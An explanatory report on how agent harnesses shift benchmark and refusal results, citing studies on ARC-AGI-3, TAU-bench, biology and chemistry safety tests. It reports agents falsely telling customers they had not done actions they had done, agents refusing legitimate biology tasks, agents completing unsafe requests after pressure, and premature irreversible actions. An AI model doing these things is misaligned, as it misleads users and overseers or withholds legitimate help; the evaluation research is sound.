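A model's score can change a great deal with the harness, even when its version, settings and serving route stay the same. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 games, reported in its September 2026 post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. A harness can affect results through what it shows the model, which tools it offers, how it handles mistakes and when it stops a run. It can also change how often a model refuses. Some harnesses do so much of the task themselves that the choice of model hardly matters.

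### What stays in the context

An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 must remember what it has learned about each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

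OpenAI changed both settings. Its version of the harness kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, which is called *compaction*. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The same model's scores in Lehmann and Vahdati's ten evaluations, which used another harness, had a standard deviation of 4 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gain of 25. OpenAI gives only a combined score for the two changes, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. The company also has an interest in the result, since it recommends that developers use its API with these settings.

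ARC Prize's later test of GPT-6 Astra is more independent evidence. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the features OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
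|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is still 36 points when both harnesses use maximum effort. It is at least that large at every other level, so a lucky run can't explain it. Reasoning effort affects scores a lot in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter, partly because scores close to 100% leave little room for differences. A tester's conclusion about effort would therefore depend on the harness. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter also cost less ($17,332 against $26,098).

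Comparing scores from different harnesses can make a new model's progress look larger than it is. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement on that harness is still very large, at about 55 points, but the headlines implied about 92.

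A harness can also put the wrong things into the context. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found two examples when they searched the logs of their agents:

- AssistantBench, a test of web research, tells agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information. The harness told them to return an answer anyway and set a separate field to "false". Some models therefore wrote an explanation of why they had no answer, and the grader marked it as a wrong answer.
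- One of TAU-bench's own harnesses adds worked examples to the context. Some of these were actual tasks from the test, so the researchers excluded all results from this harness.

### Tools and error messages

Tools can change how a model approaches a task. In the Standard harness, Astra kept track of each game in a compact notation of its own. ARC Prize also tested it in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run code. There, for a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to navigate, fight and predict the guards' patrols, and another to check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

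The wording of an error message can matter as much as the tool itself. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) describe an example from ComtradeBench, their test of data collection, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. The agent downloads trade records page by page from a simulated service, removes duplicates and summary rows, and submits the rest. Pages are numbered from 1, but GPT-4o always started by requesting page 0. The service rejected the request with an error that included the flag "retry: true", which it also used for temporary faults.

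In 14 of 30 runs, GPT-4o tried page 1 after three or four rejections and then solved the task. In the other 16, it repeated the same request between four and nine times and then submitted an empty file. It cleaned the data correctly whenever it downloaded any. A message saying that page numbers start at 1 might have prevented most of the failures, but the researchers did not try other wordings. The original wording probably doesn't fully explain the failures, because four newer models solved the same task every time with the same tools.

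On two of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, nearly every run, including successful ones, contained at least one failed tool call. Agents that corrected a mistake partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. A harness that makes errors easier to understand could therefore raise scores considerably, although the difference in success rates may partly reflect that better agents recover more often.

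### Parsing and retries

TAU-bench comes with four harnesses that respond differently to badly formatted output. Zhang and colleagues found that its tool-calling harness ends the run if a tool call contains invalid JSON. Its ReAct harness, in which the model writes some reasoning and then an action, lets the run continue. If the model requests several tools at once, the tool-calling harness executes only the first.

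Small differences in error handling add up over a long run. Suppose a model makes one call per step, and each call has an independent 1% chance of being invalid. A harness that stops at the first invalid call would end 26% of 30-step runs early, while one that allows one retry per step would end only 0.3% early. The model's error rate is the same in both cases, but a tester who looks only at success rates would think the model had become much more reliable.

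### Checks before the final answer

Some harnesses end the run at the first submission, while others let the model check its answer and try again. To measure how much this matters, UK AISI tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the same harness, which allowed up to 999 submissions per run (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). After each submission, the harness prompted the model to refine its answer or try a different approach. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in five of those runs the harness also told it whether its answer was correct.

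The table shows how much the success rate rose from the first submission to the best result.

| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |

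The difference between the two columns is statistically significant only for the first two benchmarks. The gains without feedback also need careful interpretation, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, and a user would need to know which submission to trust. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

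Outside a test, an agent rarely has a perfect way to check its answers. A harness can still prompt the model to check its own work, for example by writing automated tests. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that took such steps were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This doesn't show that forcing every agent to run checks would help as much, because agents may be more likely to check their work when they are already close to a solution.

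### Step and token budgets

A run can also fail because the harness stops it too early. McFadyen and colleagues gave their agents far more tokens than usual and recorded when each run first reached its best score. This shows what the score would have been at any smaller budget, assuming the model would have worked the same way. The budgets count both the text the model reads and the text it writes.

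| Benchmark | Usual budget | Extended budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |

Budgets may still matter for coding, even though the gains on the last two benchmarks were small. The usual budgets there were already large, and the researchers less than doubled them. A much tighter limit could still lower the scores. HealthBench is a clearer example of a test where longer runs don't help, because the average score rose by only 0.3 points when the budget grew from 16,000 tokens to 10 million.

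Models differed widely around these averages, and the FrontierMath sample contained only 12 problems. On that benchmark, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier than the newer ones. A small budget can therefore make a new model's lead look smaller than it is. The same may be true of dangerous capabilities, since all ten models were still improving on a separate set of 71 hacking challenges when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

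A limit on the length of a single answer can make a task impossible, however good the model is. One ComtradeBench task requires the agent to submit 750 rows in one tool call, and each row takes about 54 tokens. An output limit of 6,000 tokens therefore allows at most 111 rows, or 15% of the data. Zhang and colleagues excluded this task from their main results because it measured the output limit more than the models' decisions.

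### The harness a model was trained in

Developers often train a model in a particular harness, so the model may do worse in an unfamiliar one. OpenAI gives this as one reason for its models' results on ARC-AGI-3, because it trains them with retained reasoning and compaction. This explanation is plausible, but losing earlier reasoning would probably hurt any model, whatever harness it had trained in.

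The KTH experiment allows a more direct test of whether training ties a model to its harness, because DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B after further training in R2E-Gym. The model gained more from that training in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym, the opposite of what we would expect if the training had tied it to R2E-Gym.

| Harness | Qwen3-32B | DeepSWE-preview | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym (used in training) | 23.9% | 34.4% | 10.5 points |
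| nano-agent (new to both models) | 16.4% | 31.4% | 15.0 points |

At each model's suggested temperature, DeepSWE-preview still scored higher in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent, but so did Qwen3-32B, and by a wider margin. DeepSWE-preview's higher score in R2E-Gym is therefore not good evidence of a match between model and harness. The experiment tested only one such pair of models, so training could still matter more in other cases.

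Devstral-2 had a much larger gap in the other direction, solving 63.5% of the tasks in nano-agent and only 34.9% in R2E-Gym. Run-to-run variance is far too small to explain this difference. The R2E-Gym harness seems to have made the model much less reliable on tasks that it could sometimes solve. At temperature 0, a single run in R2E-Gym solved 35.4% of the tasks, but 60.3% were solved in at least one of five runs, close to the 63.8% that a single run solved in nano-agent.

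Bjarnason and colleagues don't identify the cause. It may be the limit on tool calls, which they set at 500 per run in nano-agent but only 100 in R2E-Gym. The average over all 60,000 runs was about 31 calls, which suggests that most runs stayed well below either limit, but Devstral-2 may have used more than the other models. Testing Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym with a limit of 500 calls would show whether the limit is the cause.

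### Which decisions the model makes

The harness affects results most when it makes all the important decisions. On ComtradeBench's original leaderboard, two leading models, Kimi and Claude, each scored 97.5 out of 100, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

The task is supposed to test whether an agent can cope with an unreliable data service. But the original harness retried failed requests, fetched all the pages, removed duplicates and summary rows, and submitted the result. The model did little more than fill in a template, so its score was almost no evidence of how well it could handle these problems itself.

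The benchmark's grader was also faulty. It checked the form of a submission but not whether the records were correct, so it gave invented records the same score as the real ones. Correcting the grader alone would not have given the models different scores, because all seven models that Zhang and colleagues ran in the original harness submitted identical files.

The researchers use three levels to describe how much a harness leaves to the model. They scored the results at levels 0 and 2 against the true records, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises missing, duplicate and wrong rows.

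| Level | What the harness does | What the model decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Everything that affects success | How to fill in the template | All seven models score 1.000 |
| L1 | Fetches the pages and writes the final file | Whether to retry or skip a page after a fault | Three models retrieve about 83% of the records and never skip a page in 120 runs |
| L2 | Only provides the tools | Everything | Eight models average from 0 to 0.974 |

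From this they derive a condition for claims about a model's ability:

D_claimed ⊆ D_model

A harness must leave to the model every decision that the benchmark's makers claim to measure. If they claim to measure recovery from errors, for instance, the harness must not retry failed requests by itself. If the harness does make some of these decisions, the makers can either return them to the model or present the score as a result for the whole system.

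The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Models must also make different choices in practice, and those choices must affect the result. Level 1 fails this requirement. The models could retry or skip, but retrying carried no penalty, so they always retried, and more runs would not have revealed a difference in their decisions.

Llama 3.3 70B retrieved most of the records at level 1 but submitted an empty file at level 2, where it had to copy out every row itself. Its score of zero at level 2 reflects trouble producing the file more than poor decisions about faults, so level 2 is not a pure measure of the model. The evidence for the three levels comes from a single benchmark that some of the same researchers created.

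Level 0 may still be a useful harness. A company that needs trade data would be glad to get perfect results from a cheap model, but it shouldn't use those results to decide which model recovers better from errors.

### Four harnesses with one run each

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the harness affects scores on TAU-bench. They ran three models in all four of the benchmark's harnesses on the same 15 customer-service tasks, with one run per task. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the customer throughout, although it was also one of the models tested.

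| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling: structured tool calls | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot: worked examples in the context | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act: actions written as text | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct: reasoning followed by an action | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's score was 0.267 lower in the ReAct harness than in the tool-calling harness, a difference of four tasks out of 15. The models' ranking also changed with the harness. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in the Act harness but came last in ReAct. ReAct did worst despite its more tolerant parser, so lenient error handling does not guarantee a better score.

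The researchers then repeated one cell of the table without changing anything. Sonnet's score in the tool-calling harness rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because two tasks that had failed now succeeded. If this run had come first, the gap between Sonnet's best and worst harness would have been 0.333 instead of 0.200, and the researchers would have concluded, purely because of chance, that the harness matters considerably more for this model.

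With one run per cell, the effect of the harness can't be separated from run-to-run variance. Even GPT-4o's drop is weak evidence on its own. Its result changed on eight tasks, six for the worse and two for the better, and a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time if the harness made no difference. ReAct coming last for all three models is stronger evidence. If the harnesses were equally good, the same one would come last every time in only about 6% of such tests.

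If the rerun is typical, about four runs per task in each harness would usually have been enough to detect a difference of two tasks in 15. This estimate is rough because only two results changed in the rerun, too few to measure the noise well.

### Differences across larger benchmarks

Large harness effects also occur on standard tests. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Epoch AI suggests that weaker models are especially sensitive to the harness. The KTH results don't fit this pattern, since Devstral-2 was by far the strongest of the three models and had the largest gap between harnesses.

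The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compared harnesses designed for one benchmark with its own general-purpose harness, using models from 2025. The specialised harness won 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a smaller version of the coding test, and 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. If the harnesses were equally good and the comparisons independent, either harness would win at least 11 of 12 less than 1% of the time and at least 9 of 12 about 15% of the time, so the evidence of a difference is much stronger for the coding test. Both results are somewhat weaker than these figures suggest, because some comparisons used the same model at two effort levels and were not fully independent.

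The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so the better choice depends on how much a buyer values accuracy, and also on the model. In the leaderboard's web navigation tests, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse harness, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

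## Why refusals differ between runs and between harnesses

Refusals vary for the same reasons as successes, because whether the model continues at each step depends on the text in its context. They also vary because many requests are borderline cases for refusal, and because a provider's filter may stop a run that the model would have finished.

### Borderline requests

Suppose a model refuses a given request with probability r. If r is close to 0 or 1, repeated runs will nearly always agree. A borderline request has an r somewhere in between, and the chance that three independent runs don't all agree is

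3r(1 − r)

This is 3% when r is 0.99, 27% when r is 0.9 and 75% when r is 0.5.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how common such requests are. Four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 answers. The table shows the share of requests that received more than one label over the five answers at a single temperature.

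| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Refusals were clearly more consistent at temperature 0, but the KTH coding agents' scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at higher temperatures. This is probably because a chat model usually starts to refuse in its first sentence, before rounding differences are likely to change the text. An agent writes thousands more tokens, and a change in any of them could alter the rest of the run.

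The least stable requests were mostly about copyright. Of the 112 requests that Larsen's keyword search classed as copyright, 89% got the same label in fewer than 16 of 20 answers. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were that unstable. This fits the idea of a borderline request, since it is much less clear whether a model should reproduce a copyrighted text than whether it should encourage self-harm. The headline figures therefore overstate how often these models answer the most dangerous requests inconsistently.

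Measured variation also depends on how answers are labeled. When Larsen counted partial help as a refusal, the average share of requests with mixed results fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The remaining 11.4% got full help in some answers but not in others. Some of the variation comes from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave identical text all five times for 154 requests, but the judge labeled the identical answers differently for nine of those requests.

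Model judges give more reliable labels when the question is simpler. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), agreement on whether an answer was a refusal was almost perfect, with a kappa of about 0.95 for both judges, Gemini and DeepSeek. On whether an answer gave unsafe help, kappa was only 0.47 for Gemini and 0.21 for DeepSeek. A tester who changes judges is therefore more likely to reproduce a refusal rate than a rate of harmful answers.

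Refusal verdicts can change between runs even with greedy decoding and fixed requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts flipped, which it attributes to how servers batch requests. Only 12% to 58% of the answers were word-for-word identical, so most changes in wording did not affect whether the model refused. Flips in the two directions nearly cancelled, so the average refusal rate barely changed. The success rates likewise had stable averages while results on individual tasks varied.

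Larsen also estimated how reliable a single answer is. For Llama 3.1 8B, one answer matched the majority label of five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. These figures are slightly too high because the single answer was one of the five. At temperature 1, even three answers gave the majority label only 94.8% of the time.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) cites this work as evidence that models frequently alternate between refusing and complying. That claim is too strong, because each model's 20 answers all had the same label for at least 72% of requests. The models were small, answered in a single turn and used no tools. A deployed system can be far more consistent. Claude Fable 5, for example, refused in all 117 runs of the Cybench hacking challenges.

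### One refusal in a long run

An agent usually needs many model calls to finish a task, and a refusal at any of them can end the run. If each call has an independent chance q of a refusal, from either the model or the filter, the chance of at least one refusal in n calls is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Chance per call | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 6% | 18% |

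Harnesses can produce different refusal rates just because they split the same task into different numbers of calls. Suppose one harness lets the model open several files in a single call, while another makes it open them one by one, so a task takes 10 calls in the first and 30 in the second. If the model has a 2% chance of refusing at each call, it would refuse in 18% of runs in the first harness and 45% in the second. The model would look much more cautious in the second harness, although it is no more likely to refuse at any given call.

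For fewer than 5% of 30-call runs to contain a refusal, the chance of refusal per call has to be below about 0.17%. A test with single requests can easily miss a risk this small, because even 300 requests without a refusal would only rule out rates above 1%.

The assumption that calls are independent is doubtful, however, because the task text stays in the context from one call to the next. If the same 2% of tasks always led to a refusal at the first call and the others never did, the refusal rate would be 2% no matter how long the runs were. Real agents probably fall somewhere between this case and complete independence.

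Testers can use their logs to check whether longer runs carry a higher risk of refusal. For each step, they divide the number of runs that ended in a refusal at that step by the number of runs that reached it. If the result is high at the first step and close to zero afterwards, longer runs add little risk. Comparing the refusal rates of short and long runs would be misleading, because refusals cut runs short.

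### What the filter and the model can see

A provider's filter screens the text that the harness sends, the text that the model returns, or both. Two harnesses can give the filter quite different text for the same task, because each has its own instructions and tool descriptions and keeps different parts of the history. For example, one harness might paste an attached file into the first request, while another might send only the file's name and let the model run a program that reads the file and prints a few numbers. If a phrase in the file triggers the filter, it would block the first harness's opening request but might never block the second harness.

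A harness that shortens tool results, like the one Lewis tested, could also cut out the phrase before it reaches the filter. These explanations are plausible, but testing them would require a log of the exact text of every request and the filter's decision on it. An outside tester can record the requests, but doesn't always know which part of the text caused a block.

The model may also have no reason to refuse until it has used its tools. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 263 pairs of tasks that are identical except that one task in each pair has a reason to stop, such as a missing detail or two sources that contradict each other. In 97 of the pairs (37%), an agent can discover the reason only by using its tools, so the order of its actions matters. Seven of the 17 models, for example, cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted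 each other. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to take similar actions in a different order each time, so an agent may discover a problem before an irreversible step in one run and only afterwards in another.

Still, finding the problem is often not enough to make an agent stop. On tasks where only tools could reveal the reason to stop, 74% of failures occurred after a tool had already shown the agent that reason. Most of these tasks test whether an agent notices that a job has gone wrong, so the results may not carry over to requests that a model might refuse as dangerous.

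A harness also determines whether a test continues after a refusal. *BLINDSPOT* found that, under continued pressure, agents went on to complete the unsafe request in 8% of the runs that began with a refusal for Claude Opus 4.6, 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. A harness that stops at the first refusal would record all of these initially refused runs as refusals. One that continues would report a slightly lower refusal rate for Opus, but would cut Mistral's by more than half.

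### Blocks and model refusals in biology tasks

The biology test by Wintermute and colleagues, published in July 2026, shows how much of an agent's refusal rate can come from the filter. Fourteen experts wrote its 107 tasks, of which 61 are legitimate analyses adapted from published research and 46 are fictional requests with a hazard hidden in the attached data. Sixteen configurations attempted every task three times, and 4,627 of the 5,136 runs produced a scored verdict.

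Refusal rates, including blocks, ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with a concealed hazard. Anthropic's Opus models refused most often on both sets. Nearly every configuration refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazardous ones, although a well-targeted safeguard would do the opposite.

Most of these refusals were provider blocks. For instance, OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5 on 40% of the legitimate tasks, while the model itself refused 4%. The blocked runs never reached the model, so it refused about 7% of the runs that did.

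To separate blocks from model refusals, Wintermute and colleagues first searched the raw record of each run for signs of a block. For OpenAI and xAI the sign was a fixed phrase, and for Anthropic it was the API's "refusal" label. They report that all four companies filter requests but list no sign for Google, so it is unclear how they identified blocks in runs with the Gemini models. A judge model then read the remaining records and decided whether the agent itself had declined. The researchers don't report how often the judge agreed with human readers.

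The other 509 runs, about 10%, left no usable output. They stay in the denominator of the refusal rate and count as not blocked. If a configuration refused 44% of its runs and another 10% had no output, its refusal rate would be 44% under this rule and 49% if those runs were excluded. *HarnessRisk* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents in three harnesses, excludes empty responses and provider errors so that an outage isn't mistaken for a safe refusal. Neither rule counts an outage as a refusal, but the two rates are not directly comparable if runs fail more often in one harness than in another.

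Wintermute and colleagues also tested a version of the tasks in which the agent judges whether a request is acceptable instead of carrying it out. In this version, GPT-5.5 in PI refused 60% of the legitimate tasks. The filter again blocked 40% of them, and the model itself refused another 20%, or a third of the runs that reached it. Telling the model that a task might raise a biosecurity concern seems to have made it much more cautious without changing how often the filter blocked tasks. A harness whose standing instructions mention safety could have a similar effect, though this test doesn't show that any harness does.

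The researchers think the filters react mainly to the wording of a request. The better evidence for this is that the configurations refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones. The legitimate tasks contain more words that sound dangerous, while the real hazards are in files that a filter may not have seen. The correlation of 0.91 between the configurations' refusal rates on legitimate and hazardous tasks is weaker evidence, because it would also appear if some providers were stricter than others about biology, whatever their filters react to. The 16 configurations also involve only four companies, so they are not independent evidence.

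### What the biology test can show about harnesses

Wintermute and colleagues describe model and harness as independent variables, but their design only partly separates them. All ten models ran in PI, so they can be compared in one harness. Four Anthropic models also ran in Claude Code and two OpenAI models in Codex, which allows six comparisons between a native harness and PI.

No native harness ran another company's model, so if Claude models refused more often in Claude Code than in PI, the results would not show whether Claude Code makes any model more cautious or only Claude models. Running GPT-5.5 in Claude Code and a Claude model in Codex would help answer this. The researchers give the refusal rate for each configuration but report no statistical test of the difference between harnesses.

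They also note that refusals were inconsistent between runs but don't quantify the inconsistency. The error bars on their refusal rates show only the uncertainty of an average. For instance, if a configuration refused in 40% of its runs on the 61 legitimate tasks, the number of refusals per task could follow either of these patterns.

| Refusals in three runs | The same tasks refused every time | A 40% chance on every run |
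|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 tasks | 13 tasks |
| 1 | 0 tasks | 26 tasks |
| 2 | 0 tasks | 18 tasks |
| 3 | 24 tasks | 4 tasks |

A biologist whose request fails every time should rephrase it or change providers, but could just try again if it fails only sometimes. Wintermute and colleagues ran every task three times, so they could publish how many runs of each task were blocked or refused without doing any new ones. Separate counts for blocks and model refusals would be even more useful, since a filter that reacts to the wording of a request may be much more consistent than the model behind it.

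### Banking rules in five harnesses

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) varied the harness more systematically, in a simulated bank where agents had to follow a manual of conduct rules. Four open-weight models each ran on the same 156 cases in each of five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 runs. In the pipeline harness, the software looks up all the relevant records and the model makes one structured decision. In the tool loop, the model does the lookups itself. The other three harnesses are variants of the tool loop. One hides the manual behind a search tool, another adds a long customer history, and the third has a second copy of the model review each action and message.

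The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent neither broke a rule nor failed to do something it should have done.

| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Manual by search | Long history | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5 | 84.6 | 89.7 | 85.9 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 91.7 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 93.6 |
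| Gemma 4 31B | 93.6 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 91.7 | 92.3 |

Qwen's results differed by 11.5 points depending on the harness. It was the best model with a reviewer and the worst when it had to search for the rules. The harness made no detectable difference for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Results with search were weaker, plausibly because agents didn't always find the right rule. They broke a rule in 17.1% of runs where the search returned no relevant section, compared with 10.3% of runs where it returned one.

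The study's title overstates its results. A test of whether the harness affects some models more than others gave a p-value of 0.07, which Huyut calls suggestive. The evidence of a harness effect for Qwen is much stronger (p < 0.001), but that test treats the 156 cases as independent. They are 39 situations, each with two wordings and two levels of customer pressure, so the p-value is probably too small. Each case ran only once per configuration, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the study did not directly measure run-to-run variance.

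A major strength of the study is that it counts rule violations separately from over-refusals, in which an agent wrongly withholds an action. Huyut had predicted that adding the reviewer to the tool loop would make agents refuse too much. The reviewer cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4%, and over-refusals hardly changed (1.6% without it and 1.4% with it). Without separate counts, it would have been impossible to tell whether the drop in violations came with more over-refusals.

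*From Evidence to Action* gives an example of a combined failure rate hiding a change in caution. In one group of cases, a GLM model in ZCode, the harness associated with its model family, acted too early 66% of the time and wrongly failed to act 1% of the time. In Inspect, the rates were 29% and 37%. The total failure rate was almost the same in both harnesses, but users would notice a big difference in how the agent behaved.

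Huyut's results also show that an agent may claim to refuse a request it has already carried out. In 26% of the runs that broke a rule, two model judges agreed that the agent had told the customer it had not done something it had done. Typically, the agent cancelled a loan after the deadline and then told the customer it could not cancel because the deadline had passed. A grader that read only the conversation would record a correct refusal.

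Such false denials accompanied 41% of the violations in the pipeline harness. In this harness, the model writes its list of actions before its message. In several runs, it listed the wrong action and then corrected its date calculation in the message. The order of the fields in an answer can therefore affect how many apparent refusals a test records. The exact share is uncertain because the customer's follow-up message came from a script written as if the agent had refused, which may have encouraged the denials.

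### Phone agents and science agents

*PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates for four pairs of models in the harness of the same name. The harness is for agents that operate a phone, and it uses one model to plan and another to work with the screen. On 30 exploratory safety tasks, the pairs refused dangerous actions 80.0%, 86.7%, 90.0% and 90.0% of the time. All four pairs ran in the same harness, so the differences can't come from changing it.

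The refusal rates are also weak evidence of a difference between the models. If the rates cover all 30 tasks, the best and worst pairs differ by only three refusals. If both pairs had a true refusal rate of 85%, two independent samples of 30 tasks would differ by at least three refusals about 36% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that safety is sensitive to both models in a pair, but they would need repeated runs to support this.

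Studies that change the harness have found both small and very large effects. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether a multi-agent harness makes models refuse more harmless requests. With that harness, models refused 32.0% of them, somewhat more than with direct prompting, but the difference was not enough to confirm the hypothesis.

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, found much larger changes with harmful requests. They sent 50 chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, both directly and through five harnesses designed for scientific work, and ran each request three times in every configuration. The table shows the average percentage of explicit refusals for plainly worded requests.

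| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harness | 98.7 | 94.0 | 89.3 | 46.0 |
| CACTUS | 82.0 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 58.0 |
| ChemToolAgent | 84.0 | 72.7 | 66.7 | 64.7 |
| Biomni | 78.0 | 83.3 | 74.7 | 57.3 |
| STELLA | 95.3 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 43.3 |
| DrugAgent | 18.7 | 39.3 | 25.3 | 8.7 |

The standard errors over the three runs were between 0.7 and 5.0 points, so run-to-run variance can't explain the larger changes. A harness's effect also depended on the model. ChemToolAgent lowered GPT-5.5's refusal rate by 21 points but raised GPT-6 Luna's by 19, so testing only one of these models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

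A lower refusal rate did not always mean more harmful help. With GPT-5.2, moving to DrugAgent raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1.3% to 50.0%. With GPT-6 Luna, the same move cut refusals from 46.0% to 8.7%, but the rate of harmful answers stayed very low, at 2.7% before and 1.3% after. Around 90% of GPT-6 Luna's answers in DrugAgent were therefore neither explicit refusals nor harmful. Some may have been failed attempts, since DrugAgent did much worse than the plain model on general science questions in the three comparisons available. Others may have been refusals that the keyword search missed.

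Lee and colleagues don't know which part of each harness caused the changes. It could have been the instructions, the extra context, the tools or the larger number of model calls. They also don't separate provider blocks from model refusals, so a harness could have changed what the provider's filter received as well as how the model responded.

Lee and colleagues' results show some of the variation between runs. GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent gave harmful answers in 75 of 150 runs, and 36 of the 50 requests got at least one. If those 36 requests had got harmful answers all three times, the total would have been 108. The actual total was 33 lower, and each request could account for at most two of those 33, so at least 17 requests got a harmful answer in some runs but not in others. Lee and colleagues can't do the same calculation for refusals because they have only the number of refusals in each run,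 and can't tell which requests the agent refused more than once.

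## Testing model and harness as separate variables

ChemToolAgent made GPT-5.5 refuse less often and GPT-6 Luna refuse more often. Lee and colleagues could see this because they ran every model in every harness on the same requests, which statisticians call a *crossed* or factorial design. With repeated runs of each configuration, a crossed design shows how much the results depend on the model, the harness, and the particular pairing. A tester needs all three measurements to judge the claim that the harness matters more than the model.

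### Main effects, interactions and ranking reversals

The smallest crossed design has two models and two harnesses. ShellBench, which tests personal assistants on everyday tasks, contains many examples of this design. In November 2026, Koc and colleagues ran each configuration three times on each of 100 tasks at each of three levels of reasoning effort, so every score below averages 900 runs.

| Pass rate (%) | Codex | Claude Code | Average |
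|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 55.4 | 60.05 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Average | 62.35 | 59.2 | |

The *main effect* of the model is the difference between the models' average scores across both harnesses, and Fable leads by about 1.5 points. The main effect of the harness is the difference between the harnesses' average scores across both models, and Codex leads by about 3 points. But Astra scored 9.3 points lower in Claude Code than in Codex, while Fable scored 3.0 points higher. The *interaction* is the difference between these two changes, or 12.3 points. Comparing the models within each harness gives the same figure, because Astra leads by 4.7 points in Codex and trails by 7.6 in Claude Code. Such a change of leader between harnesses is called a *ranking reversal*.

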